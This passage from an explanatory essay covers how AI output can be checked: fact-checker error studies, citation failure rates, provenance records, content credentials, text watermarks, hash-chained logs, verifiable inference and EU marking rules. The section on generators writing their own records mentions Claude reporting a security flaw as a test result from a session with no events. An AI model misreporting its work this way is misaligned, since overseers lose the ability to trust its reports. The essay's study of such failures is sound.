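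The fact-checker in *GauntletScore* (2026) gives each part of a claim to more than one reader to guard against misreadings in the third stage. This helps only if the readers make different mistakes.

### Errors after the evidence has been found

Developers often try to improve fact-checkers by making them search more. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) tests whether searching is the main problem. The study used 293 claims from three public datasets. Two are based on Wikipedia, and the third, AVeriTeC, contains real claims from the web. For each claim, human annotators had recorded the relevant evidence and a label, such as "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information". An open model with 9 billion parameters judged each claim using at most eight retrieved passages. Fixed rules then checked the model's verdict and could replace it with "not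 enough information".

The researchers first limited the collection to passages the annotators had selected, which made searching easy. A single search then found all the recorded evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. The system still got 78 of the 293 claims wrong, including 56 for which the judge had the complete evidence. It answered "not enough information" for 34 claims that the annotators had marked as supported or refuted. The judge had the complete evidence for 33 of these, but it abstained on 15, and the rules overrode its verdict on the other 18.

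One claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. According to the retrieved passage, the holiday honours those contributions. The judge correctly reasoned that the claim was refuted, but entered "supported" as its verdict. Because no passage backed that verdict, the rules changed it to "not enough information". This kind of contradiction occurred five times, and a rule that derived the verdict from the judge's assessment of each passage would have given the right answer every time.

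Another rule was meant for claims about what somebody said. It looked for reporting words, so it reviewed the claim "35% of revenue goes to states", apparently because "states" can be a verb. It withheld ten verdicts, seven of which had been right. On the 100 AVeriTeC claims, the rules together reduced correct answers from 71 to 65, one fewer than always answering "refuted" would get.

Some of the judge's abstentions are defensible. For example, the annotators accepted that a film described as science fiction can't be a horror film, but the judge abstained. Such disagreements are about how much inference a verdict allows, which the specification should settle.

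Pavlíček and colleagues then gave ten judges from eight model families identical passages for each claim. Depending on the judge, between 17 and 82 of the 215 claims that the annotators had marked as supported or refuted (8% to 38%) ended in an abstention. The judges themselves returned most of the 476 abstentions, and the rules produced the other 85. Larger models did not abstain less. The 9-billion-parameter model had the fewest abstentions, at 17, while a 122-billion-parameter model from the same family had 28. Nobody checked whether the passages contained enough evidence, so some of the abstentions may have been correct.

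Accuracy did fall, by 17 to 29 points, when the system had to search all of Wikipedia or a large archive of web pages for evidence. On the Wikipedia claims, the system was right about as often as before when evidence existed, but it got only 14 of the 65 claims marked "not enough information" right, down from 49. With more pages on the subject available, it tended to give a definite verdict. The researchers did not check whether those verdicts were justified.

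An agent that chose its own searches used about nine times as many model calls as a single search, with no clear gain. On 714 further Wikipedia claims, the agent was right 54.2% of the time, compared with 55.7% for the single search. A developer should therefore first check whether the right passage reaches the judge, and record the verdict before and after any rules change it.

### How often citations fail

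Citations are supposed to save readers from searching for evidence themselves. A citation fails if the source does not exist, the link does not work, or the source does not support the claim.

Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, asked models without web access to supply a missing reference for 69 biomedical passages. The models invented a paper in 55.4% of their responses, and the five models released in 2026 did so in 35.3%. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, 10.2%, partly because it declined to answer about half the time. Of the references it gave, 21.3% were invented. The test may be harder than ordinary use, since 50 of the passages had been published with a fabricated reference and perhaps no real paper fits them.

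Even when a reference led to a real paper, its author list was right only about half the time. Models usually gave the correct first author and invented the others.

Web search reduces fabrication but does not eliminate it. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested links from ten models and research agents, mostly from 2024 and 2025. Depending on the system, 5% to 18% of the links did not work. For 3% to 13%, the Internet Archive had no record of the page, which suggests the page never existed.

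A working link doesn't show that the cited page supports the claim. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write research reports. The leading models' links worked at least 94% of the time, but the cited pages supported the facts in only 39% to 77% of cases. More searching lowered the share of supported facts. When the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the share fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The method probably overstates the problem somewhat, because it applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it. It also judged each source separately, so a sentence that needs two sources together could be marked unsupported by both.

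Two 2026 studies of Google's summaries show how much estimates of citation support depend on the questions and the method. Xu and colleagues used popular searches, about half of them about sport, and found that the cited pages did not support 11.0% of 98,020 claims. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, in *Does the Citation Matter?*, used health questions and estimated that the cited pages supported only 56.7% of the statements with citations. One summary told a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, which none of its cited pages advised. Their test was also stricter, because they compared each statement only with the pages attached to it, while Xu and colleagues compared each claim with every page the summary cited.

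Agnoli and colleagues also graded the summaries against criteria written by physicians, using GPT-4.1 as the grader. Summaries whose statements matched their sources were no more accurate than the others. This is possible because a summary can faithfully repeat a page's mistake, or state something true and cite the wrong page.

The errors spread into published work. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) summarises an audit of about 2.5 million biomedical papers, which found that one paper in 2,828 contained a fabricated reference in 2023, and one in 277 in early 2026. *GauntletScore* reports that by November 2026 a public database listed 2,292 court cases with fabricated or suspect AI-generated content.

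### What fixed rules can settle

An ordinary program can detect some of these failures by answering the questions in the left column of this table. The questions in the right column need interpretation by a person or a model.

| A program can settle | Needs interpretation |
|---|---|
| Does the cited paper exist? | Does it support the claim? |
| Do the quoted words appear in it? | Is the quotation fair to its context? |
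| Is the sum right? | Are these the right numbers to add? |
| When did the publisher date the page? | Is the publisher reliable? |

A rule gives the same answer every time it receives the same input. When it fails, a developer can find the faulty condition and repair it. Model judges lack this stability. When Pavlíček and colleagues reran one of their tests with identical requests, the judge's verdict changed on 20 of the 293 claims, although they had turned off random sampling.

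Rules can also be very simple. Rao and colleagues wrote a link checker in 83 lines of code and let models use it to correct their own citations. The share of broken links fell below 1% for all three models tested, and for GPT-5.1 it fell from 16.0% to 0.6%. A weaker model, GPT-5 nano, ran the checker but kept proposing links that the checker had flagged.

However, a rule detects only the fault it tests for. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) compared ways to find false entries in bibliographies. One rule looked up each entry's DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers give to papers. It missed most false entries, because a false entry can carry the DOI of a real paper. The last column below applies the precision formula to a set of references in which 2% are false, a rate that Kim and colleagues consider realistic for conference submissions.

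| Method | False entries caught | Correct entries flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOI lookup | 22% | 4% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 without tools | 92% | 16% | 10% |
| GPT-5.1 with database searches | 97% | 48% | 4% |
| Rules, then Sonnet 4.6 for unclear cases | 99% | 4% | 35% |

GPT-5.1 tended to flag an entry as soon as one database lacked it, but every database lacks some real papers. The combined method did best because its rules compare several details of each entry and pass only unclear cases to the model. Kim and colleagues developed those rules alongside the benchmark, so the result is an upper limit. Even at that limit, about two in three flags would be false alarms, so a person should check each flag before anyone accuses an author of fabrication.

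Whether a reference is false can depend on the definition. If it names a real paper but the wrong conference, some checkers classify it as fabricated and others as a mistake. Kim and colleagues found that this choice changes which checker ranks first.

Passing every rule on the left of the table doesn't make a claim true. In the zelpradine example, the trial report exists, and the words "fell by 12 mmHg" appear in it. A program can confirm that 12 − 7 = 5, but someone has to know that the placebo result should be subtracted. Reliability is even harder to reduce to a rule, including when a signed record shows who published a page. Xu and colleagues used credibility ratings of news sites and found that Google's summaries cited better sources than its ordinary results did. But Agnoli and colleagues checked health pages for things such as named authors and disclosed funding, and found that the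 summaries' sources were worse on four of six criteria.

Rules are therefore most useful as a first step. They can remove broken references and fetch the cited passage, which leaves the model with a narrower question about one claim and one document. Models seem to handle such narrow tasks better. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) traced citation errors through three multi-agent research systems. Agents that summarised a single document made mistakes in 1% to 15% of sampled sentences, while one that summarised all the results of a search made them in 62%.

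### Tests by outcome

If every document about a blood pressure drug repeats the same mistake, comparing them won't reveal it. An experiment can, because patients' blood pressure doesn't depend on what a model has read or on who wants the claim to be true. As in Freivalds' test, the prediction has to be fixed before the result is known. Someone who measures 20 unrelated outcomes, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, has a 64% chance of finding at least one apparent effect of a useless drug.

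Experiments are also slow and costly. Suppose individual changes in blood pressure have a standard deviation $\sigma$, and a trial should have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference $\delta$, with a 5% chance of a false positive. The number of patients needed in each group is about

$$n = 2\,(1.64+0.84)^2\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\delta^2} \approx 12.3\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

With $\sigma = 15$ mmHg and $\delta = 5$ mmHg, the trial needs about 110 patients in each group. Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number.

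A drug trial with a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 5% is a fallible verifier. If one in ten proposed drugs works, 64% of positive results are correct. A second positive trial raises this to 97% if its errors are independent of the first trial's. A replication that uses the same badly calibrated monitors may repeat the original error.

Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, contrasts biology with mathematics, where a system can check huge numbers of candidates at almost no cost. Each biological test is slow and expensive and gives only part of the answer. Laboratories have confirmed several findings by AI systems, but Zitnik considers the evidence that AI can learn from repeated rounds of experiment still largely anecdotal.

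Wik (2026) reports in *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* that researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden added language models and automated reasoning to a laboratory robot called Eve. The system proposes hypotheses about brewer's yeast, recommends experiments and evaluates the results. The evidence comes from experiments on real yeast, but the same system helps choose the experiments and interpret the results, so generation and verification are only partly separate. To judge any such system, readers need to know how many hypotheses it tested as well as how many it confirmed, because with a 5% false positive rate, testing 200 false hypotheses would produce about ten confirmations.

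Forecasts test claims about the future without a laboratory. The question has to say exactly what counts as "yes", by what date and according to which source. Once the answer is known, a common measure is the *Brier score*, $(p-o)^2$, where $p$ is the forecast probability and $o$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If the event's true probability is $q$, the expected score is

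$$q(1-q) + (p-q)^2$$

The first part is the same for every forecaster, and the second is zero only when $p=q$. A forecaster therefore gets the best expected score by reporting the probability it believes, which removes the incentive to exaggerate.

A single outcome is weak evidence about the accuracy of a 70% forecast, since such events should fail to happen 30% of the time. If only 60% of a model's 70% forecasts come true, an evaluator needs about 170 independent questions for an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level. Some of those questions may take years to resolve, and by then the developer may have replaced the model. Testing on past events is faster, but it works only if neither the training data nor the search results reveal what happened.

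## What does a record of origin show?

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence that scientists adapted for editing genes. Hunt (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the result "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work by a team there. The team had been sharing that work with Claude. Anthropic says it does not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team cannot read them, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

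The two sides disagreed about where the finding came from, not whether it was correct. A laboratory could test what the enzymes do, which was still unknown in early October, but the result would be the same whoever had found them first. Settling the dispute would require a record of what the agents had read, what instructions they had received and who could see the Copenhagen conversations.

### The parts of a provenance record

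*PROV Model Primer* (Gil and Miles, 2013) explains W3C's standard way of writing such records. An *entity* is an item, such as a document, a dataset or a chart. An *activity* is a process that makes or changes entities. An *agent* is a person, organisation or program with some responsibility for an activity. Links show which entities an activity used, which it generated, and which entities derive from others. Each revision counts as a new entity, so readers can distinguish the draft an editor approved from the one that was published.

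In one example, a blogger suspects an error in a newspaper's chart of crime figures. She follows the chart's record of origin and finds that an employee of a chart company grouped a government dataset by region and then drew the chart. The error could be in the dataset, the grouping or the drawing, and she now knows to compare the chart with the grouped data and the grouped data with the original dataset.

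A record for an AI-written article on zelpradine, the invented blood pressure drug, might look like this:

| Entity | Activity that generated it | Responsible agent | Derived from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved passages | Web search | Search tool | Trial report, health article |
| First draft | Model call | Model and version, acting for the publisher | Passages, prompt |
| Second draft | Edit | Editor | First draft |
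| Web page | Publication | Publisher | Second draft |

Suppose the web page repeats the mistaken claim that zelpradine lowers blood pressure by 12 mmHg. A reader who follows the links back finds the claim in both drafts and in the health article, which ignored the placebo group. The mistake existed before the model wrote anything, and the editor missed it. If the researchers withdraw their trial report, the publisher can also follow the links forward to find every page that depends on it.

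The record is weakest at the model call. It can show that the health article was in the model's context, but not that the model took the number from there. The same number may have been in the training data, and nothing links a sentence to the training documents that influenced it.

*The PROV Data Model*, the documentation of a software library for provenance records, describes a record as somebody's account of what happened and notes that two people can write conflicting accounts that both follow the standard. Readers therefore need to know who wrote a record and whether anyone has altered it.

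### How content credentials work

C2PA's content credentials answer those two questions with a digital signature. Suppose an AI service generates an image and signs it:

1. The service computes a *hash* of the image, a short string of characters that changes completely if a single pixel changes. Nobody knows a way to make two different files with the same hash.
2. It writes *assertions* about the image, for example that a generative model created it on a certain date. The hash goes into one of them.
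3. It lists the hashes of all the assertions in a *claim*, and signs the claim with a private key that only the service has.
4. It attaches the assertions, the claim and the signature to the file. It also attaches a signing certificate, which links the matching public key to the company's name. (This is a different thing from a certificate that makes an answer easy to verify.)
5. The reader's software recomputes the hashes and uses the public key to check the signature. It then checks who vouches for the certificate. One authority signed it, another may have signed that authority's certificate, and the chain has to end at an authority on the software's list of trusted ones.

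With $pk$ for the public key, $\sigma$ for the signature, $H$ for the hash function and $h$ for the hash in the assertion, the main conditions are

$$\text{Verify}(pk,\ \text{claim},\ \sigma)=\text{true}\qquad\text{and}\qquad H(\text{image})=h$$

The first shows that someone with the private key signed this claim, and the second shows that they signed it for this image. If someone crops the image in a program that supports the standard, the program signs a new record that describes the crop and includes the old record.

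The easiest way to defeat the system is to remove the record. A screenshot copies the pixels without it, and many websites discard attached data when they compress uploads. A missing record is therefore very weak evidence. Suppose half the images on a website are AI-generated, 90% of those have no record, and 99% of the real photographs have none either. The probability that an image without a record is AI-generated is then

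$$\frac{0.5\times 0.90}{0.5\times 0.90+0.5\times 0.99}\approx 48\%$$

Without looking for a record, the reader would have said 50%.

A thief who steals a private key can also sign anything in the owner's name until the owner notices and revokes the certificate. Time stamps from an independent service limit the damage, because they show which signatures date from before the theft. Keys can also be misused without being stolen. In September 2025 Nikon suspended its signing service and revoked its certificates after a photographer showed that one camera's multiple-exposure mode would put a valid signature on a picture the camera had not taken.

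A camera that works correctly will still sign a photograph of a screen displaying a fake image, and the signature will correctly show that this camera took the picture. Similarly, a signed statement that nobody used AI shows who made the statement, but not whether it is true.

### Watermarks

People usually copy text without the file it came in, so records attached to the file help little. A *watermark* is a pattern in the content itself. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) describes one that Anthropic announced for future Claude models. It slightly influences the choice of words and adds no hidden characters. A detector can estimate how likely it is that Claude helped to write a text, but cannot trace the text to a person, an organisation or a conversation.

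A scheme that Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023 shows how a text watermark can work, though Anthropic's method may differ. Before the model produces each token, the software uses a secret key and the preceding text to divide the vocabulary into a "green" half and a "red" half, and makes the green tokens slightly more probable. Someone who writes without the key will pick green tokens about half the time. If $g$ of the $T$ tokens in a text are green, the detector computes

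$$z=\frac{g-T/2}{\sqrt{T/4}}$$

which measures how far the count is above chance, in standard deviations. Suppose 60% of the tokens are green. The table gives the probability that text without the watermark would have at least that share.

| Length of text | $z$ | Probability without a watermark |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 1.4 | Roughly 1 in 10 |
| 200 tokens | 2.8 | Roughly 0.3% |
| 800 tokens | 5.7 | Roughly 1 in 100 million |

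A university that used the 200-token result as its threshold would wrongly flag about 30 out of 10,000 essays that students wrote themselves. It could require a higher $z$, but would then miss more watermarked essays.

A text watermark survives copying, but not heavy rewriting. Paraphrasing the text with another model replaces many of the tokens and weakens the pattern. A list of capital cities has almost no room for a pattern, because each entry has only one correct answer. Anyone who runs a downloadable model on their own computer can switch the watermark off, and an attacker who learns enough about the pattern can imitate it in text the model never wrote. A watermark also holds far less information than a signed record. It may show that a model was involved, but not which sources it used or who edited the result.

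### Why the generator must not write its own record

In the Anthropic session described at the start, Claude reported a security flaw as a test result, although the test session contained no events. In W3C's terms, the report described an activity that never took place. A signature would only have shown that nobody had altered the false report.

An agent can generate an account of its work whether or not it did the work, whereas a tool's log is produced by running the tool. A program that runs tests can record the time, the command, the result and the hash of the code it tested, and it adds an entry only when a test runs. An entry is therefore evidence that a test ran, but only if the agent has no permission to edit the log.

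To make tampering visible, the logging software can store each entry $e_i$ with a hash that also depends on the hash before it:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, e_i)$$

In a hash-chained log, changing or deleting an old entry changes every later hash. If an outside party keeps a copy of the latest hash, even the log's owner can't alter earlier entries without being detected, although the owner could still have left an event out when it happened. Logs also cover only the tools that write to them. And if an agent runs a test that checks nothing, the log will accurately record that the test passed.

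Software companies faced a version of this problem before coding agents existed. Users download a compiled program and can't see which source code it came from. An open framework called in-toto defines a format for *attestations*, signed statements about how someone produced a piece of software. An attestation identifies the program by its hash and can name the source code, the build instructions and the service that compiled it. A related standard, SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), grades how hard it is to forge this information:

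- at level 1, a record of the build exists, but may be unsigned;
- at level 2, a hosted build service generates and signs the record;
- at level 3, the service also keeps the signing key out of reach of the project's own build instructions.

Level 3 suits coding agents well. An agent may write both the program and its build instructions, but it can't forge the statement of what the service built.

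The backdoor discovered in 2024 in XZ Utils, a widely used compression package, shows what an attestation could and could not catch. A trusted maintainer had hidden the malicious code in the public source, disguised as test data, and had put the script that activated it only in the release archive. An attestation linking the archive to the public source could have exposed the extra script, but not the disguised code, because that code was in the source.

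### Which model produced the output?

*Prioritizing Technical Governance Investments* (Trager, 2025) distinguishes verifying a system that you control from verifying one that somebody else runs. Someone who pays to use a large model over the internet doesn't control it. The provider could save money by secretly answering with a smaller or more compressed model, and its own logs are weak evidence that it did not. There are three main ways to get better evidence.

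Trusted hardware can show which model produced an output. The processor contains a secret key, and its manufacturer vouches for the matching public key. The processor hashes the software and model weights as they load, then signs those hashes together with the output and a random number that the customer has just sent. The random number prevents the provider from reusing an old signature. The customer then compares the hashes with those of the promised model. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek et al., 2025) reports that running models in the protected mode of Nvidia's H100 chips reduced the amount of text generated per second by only 4–8%.

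The customer still has to trust the manufacturer and whoever has physical access to the machine, usually the provider or its data centre. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Chuang and colleagues attached a device costing under $1,000 to a server's memory and extracted the keys that Intel's processors use for such signatures. The keys let them make unprotected jobs look protected, including jobs on Nvidia's chips.

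A cryptographic proof doesn't depend on secure hardware. The provider publishes a *commitment* to the weights $w$, a short string that fixes them without revealing them. For each input $x$ and output $y$, it then proves that

$$y=f_w(x)$$

where $f_w$ is the model with those weights. The techniques descend from the interactive proofs discussed earlier, so a provider that ran a different model has only a negligible chance of producing a valid proof. The obstacle is the provider's work. In *zkLLM* (2024), Sun, Li and Zhang needed almost 15 minutes to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters, which normally takes less than a second. Qu and colleagues (2025), in *zkGPT*, reduced the time for GPT-2 to under 25 seconds, but GPT-2 is a small model from 2019. These systems also replace the model's decimal arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic, so they prove a close approximation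 of the usual computation.

The third way is to run some of the requests again. If the provider cheats on a fraction $f$ of them and an auditor rechecks $k$ at random, the auditor finds at least one case with probability

$$1-(1-f)^k$$

With $f = 1\%$, 300 checks give a 95% chance of detection. As in Freivalds' test, the provider must deliver its answers before it learns which requests the auditor will check.

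An honest rerun may still differ slightly from the original. Chips round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in another order can change the last digits and occasionally the next token. In *DiFR* (Karvonen et al., 2025), the provider and the auditor use the same random numbers to select tokens, which leaves few legitimate differences. From 300 tokens of output, this method could distinguish a model compressed to 4 bits per weight from the original with an AUROC above 0.999. In *TOPLOC* (Ong et al., 2025), the provider also saves a summary of the model's internal calculations, which takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. The auditor needs the model's weights for either method. An open model's weights are already available, but the developer of a closed model has to give them to someone it trusts.

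All three methods establish which computation ran. If the model has wrongly learned that zelpradine lowers blood pressure by 12 mmHg, a flawless proof will show only that the model produced that claim. A proof that leaves out the input can also mislead readers, because anyone can tell a model to repeat a sentence word for word and then truthfully present the sentence as its output.

### What the law required by December 2026

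Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to make AI-generated audio, images, video and text detectable, and to mark them so that software can recognise them. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed several parts of the Act, gave systems already on the market until 2 December to comply. Both dates have passed. Faegre Drinker (2026), a law firm, puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

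The law requires much less than a full provenance record. The European Commission (2026) explains in its guidelines that a mark concerns how content was made, not who made it. Providers don't have to keep a history of sources and changes. Source code and its comments, grammar corrections and translations are exempt, but AI-generated summaries need a mark.

Organisations that use AI systems must visibly label deepfakes, even if the provider has added a hidden mark. They must also disclose that AI wrote or altered a published text on a matter of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility. The Commission says the review has to include fact-checking by someone who knows the subject. A spelling check or a review by another AI system does not count, and any substantive AI edit after the editor's approval cancels the exemption. Human verification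 can thus replace disclosure of origin, so a reader who sees no label can't tell whether a person wrote the text or only checked it.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* offers companies a way to show that they comply. Signing it is voluntary. By the end of July about 190 organisations had signed, among them Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, according to the European Commission (2026). IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news media, summarises the main commitments:

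- attach digitally signed and time-stamped information on whether content is AI-generated;
- add an imperceptible watermark;
- keep existing marks, where feasible, when the system transforms somebody else's content;
- offer the public a free way to detect the marks;
- make the detectors of different providers work together by 2 February 2027.

The code leaves logging optional. IPTC considers C2PA the only technology that meets the requirement for signed information, though the code does not name C2PA. The law firm Freshfields notes that text must carry a watermark only if it is longer than 200 tokens, or about 150 words. Uuk reports that Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting, defends the threshold by arguing that watermarks reduce quality only in very short texts. Detection is also least reliable in short texts.

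The EU is not alone in this. China has required visible labels and hidden marks on AI-generated content since September 2025.

### Which records could settle the enzyme dispute?

Neither these marking duties nor proof of origin would help with the enzyme finding, because Anthropic had openly credited Claude and nobody doubted that Claude produced the output. The possible explanations require different records.

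The Copenhagen work could have reached the model through training, which Anthropic denies. If the model's training ended before the team's first relevant conversation, the dates alone would rule this out. Otherwise an examiner would have to search the training data for the team's text. A list of hashes would not be enough, because rewording a passage changes its hash.

Anthropic's biologists may have seen the conversations, though Anthropic denies this too. The system that stores the conversations could have logged everyone who opened them. Such a log would be better evidence than the biologists' own account, but it would not show whether a colleague had told them the idea.

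Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, and Hunt reports that Mestre thought it more likely that people had played a larger part in guiding the search than Anthropic suggested. The agents' instructions and tool logs could show whether a person had told the agents which kind of enzyme to look for, or whether the pattern first appeared in the results of a broad search. The two groups could also have found the same pattern independently, as often happens when scientists study the same data.

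The Copenhagen team could strengthen its case in such a dispute without publishing early by time-stamping a hash of its unpublished manuscript. It could later reveal the manuscript and prove that it existed on that date. This would establish who had the finding first, but not whether the other side knew of it. Anthropic holds most of the records that could answer that question. Because the company has a stake in the answer, an outside examiner would need access to the systems that wrote the records, not just to copies that Anthropic had selected.

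## Who should be trusted when readers cannot check for themselves?

An outside examiner with access to Anthropic's logs might settle the enzyme dispute, but everyone else would then have only the examiner's word. Most readers usually have to rely on someone else's check, because few people own a machine that can recheck a 62-gigabyte proof, or know enough medicine to notice that they need to subtract the placebo result when reading a trial report.

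A person or institution that checks claims for readers is also a verifier, and can accept false claims or reject true ones. Its competence and its access to the evidence both matter, because even a brilliant cryptographer can't test a press release's claims from the press release alone. Independence matters because the generator's owner usually wants a particular verdict. A verifier that can lose money, a licence or its reputation by being wrong has a reason to check more carefully before approving a claim. Two cryptography announcements, made two days apart in late 2026, show how much these conditions affect what an outsider can conclude.

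### Two discoveries in cryptography

On 30 November Anthropic published results on lattice cryptography, with machine-checked proofs. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Some lattice problems seem hard even for quantum computers, so the newest US encryption standards rely on them. Anthropic's main result was a quantum algorithm for attacking certain problems about structured lattices, the kind the standards use.

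Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had shared the results with several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of outside experts. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concludes that the attack does not break the standards. A proof alone could not have established this. If the lattice has components of size $n$, the algorithm takes roughly

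$$n^{\,c\log_2 n}$$

steps, where $c$ depends on the number of components. The standards use $n = 256$, which gives $2^{64c}$ steps. With $c = 1$ that would be alarming, but with $c = 16$ it would be $2^{1024}$, far more than any computer could ever carry out. A theorem about how the work grows with $n$ can leave $c$ open, so somebody has to estimate the actual cost. CIRG did so, partly with the help of AI models, and found that $2^{1000}$ quantum operations would fall far short even for the smallest versions of the standards. It expects the attack to improve.

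The US standards agency, NIST (2026), announced on 3 December that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards. NIST has the expertise to do this, but it was judging its own work. Outsiders don't have to depend on its verdict, because the papers are public and any cryptographer who finds a more efficient attack can publish it.

Readers still have to take part of Anthropic's report on trust. Anthropic said it had found no better attack on *unstructured* lattices, and CIRG counts this as some evidence that they are secure. But a kernel can't check a failed search, and the strength of that evidence depends on how hard the searcher tried. The panel therefore asks AI companies to share what they attempted and how much effort they spent on each system.

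Almost none of this is possible with the other discovery. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed weaknesses in some cryptography now in use. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but that the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to the new standards at once. Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that they had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They named no algorithms, withheld their methods, and said they had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when.

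Outsiders have had to guess the rest. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains the cryptography library of the programming language Go, examined which methods the NSA now discourages. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026), he inferred that 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect much of the web, are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. Steven Bellovin, in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), notes that the NSA still accepts RSA, an older method that relies on the difficulty of factoring. He takes this as a sign that AI has made no progress on factoring, or possibly that it has proved factoring to be hard. But Soghoian, in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026), reports that the head of the internet company Cloudflare, which had received a briefing, advised people to assume that RSA is affected too. The Cloudflare head may have known more than Valsorda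 and Bellovin, or may just have been cautious.

Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the discovery new and "valid", according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*. The centre had learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels, so its verdict is an independent check only if British cryptographers tested the attack themselves rather than relying on the American analysis.

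| Question | Lattice results | Withheld weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Does the discovery exist? | Yes, and anyone can recheck the proofs | Very probably, on the word of companies and agencies |
| What does it affect? | Certain structured-lattice problems, but not the standards at their present sizes | Unknown, perhaps 256-bit elliptic curves |
| How much would an attack cost? | Far more than $2^{1000}$ quantum operations | Unknown |
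| Who could expose a mistake? | Any cryptographer | Only people with access |

The best public evidence for the withheld weaknesses is that Anthropic and OpenAI moved up the migration of their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027. It would be strange for them to take on that expense if they doubted the findings.

Everyone involved recommends the new standards, so the secrecy mainly affects how fast to switch. Britain has kept its 2030 deadline for the highest-priority systems, while the NSA wants the switch to speed up immediately. Their audiences may explain some of the difference, since SMBlog points out that the NSA has secrets to protect for 75 years or more. A rushed upgrade can cause failures at a hospital or a bank, and outsiders can't weigh that risk against the risk of an attack without knowing what resources the attack would require.

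Soghoian understands that the people who have received briefings must keep them secret and would lose access if they spoke. He wants the government to brief cryptographers and let them talk, and he wants NIST to speak for the government because many cryptographers distrust the NSA. The companies have good reasons to withhold an attack method while systems remain exposed, but they could still prove they have one. Outsiders could create a key pair, give the companies the public half and ask for the secret half, which is easy to check. This would work only if the attack is practical to run, and it would reveal which algorithm is weak.

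### First Proof

Most mathematics that AI produces is written in prose, and people have to read it. The First Proof project organises such reading. Its first round, in February 2026, had no formal grading. According to Harvard FAS's *Inquiry & Impact*, the organisers found some AI solutions nearly impossible to vet and could not always tell how much people had helped the AI.

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the second round, for which mathematicians contributed ten research problems that they had solved but not published. The organisers ran four AI systems themselves, with a 24-hour limit and no human help, and obtained 39 solutions. Thirty experts graded the solutions, with two or three assigned to each. The referees saw animal names, such as Ocelot and Badger, instead of the systems' names, so they could not knowingly favour a company. Seven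 of the ten problems received at least one passing solution, meaning one that was essentially flawless or needed only minor corrections.

A third round in October used ten new problems and took points off for wrong answers, since each one wastes a referee's time. *From Solvers to Research* gives the number of problems each system passed:

| System | Problems passed |
|---|---|
| ProofCouncil, which combines several companies' models | 9 |
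| GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | 4 |
| Siege, from Anthropic | 3 |
| Humanize, built on the open model Kimi K3 | 0 |

First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more problems than in June. But the problems and the scoring had both changed, so this is a rough measure of progress.

The referees also noticed faults that a proof checker would miss. Several second-round solutions to one problem borrowed wording from an earlier paper by the problem's contributor without citing it, sometimes line by line and including the labels. In the third round, only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations.

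First Proof has accepted unrestricted donations from Anthropic and OpenAI, whose systems it tests. Several rules limit the influence this could have. Contributors to the second round agreed not to work or consult for AI companies from March to September, the grading is blind, and the project publishes the solutions and referee reports. The project's main weakness is the amount of work grading takes. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that people have to repeat it for every new system. At the same ratio of 30 referees to 39 solutions, grading the 722 papers that OpenAI released in October would take about 555 referees.

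### Is proof a social process?

In 1979, Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem by reading, criticising, simplifying and using its proof. DeMillo and Lipton (2026) apply this argument to OpenAI's release in *The Industrialization of Noise*. They say that producing a proof takes almost no effort, but human attention is as limited as ever, and checking a proof in Lean does not replace that attention.

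Their best example is about specification. Euler's formula relates the numbers of vertices, edges and faces of a solid with flat sides:

$$V-E+F=2$$

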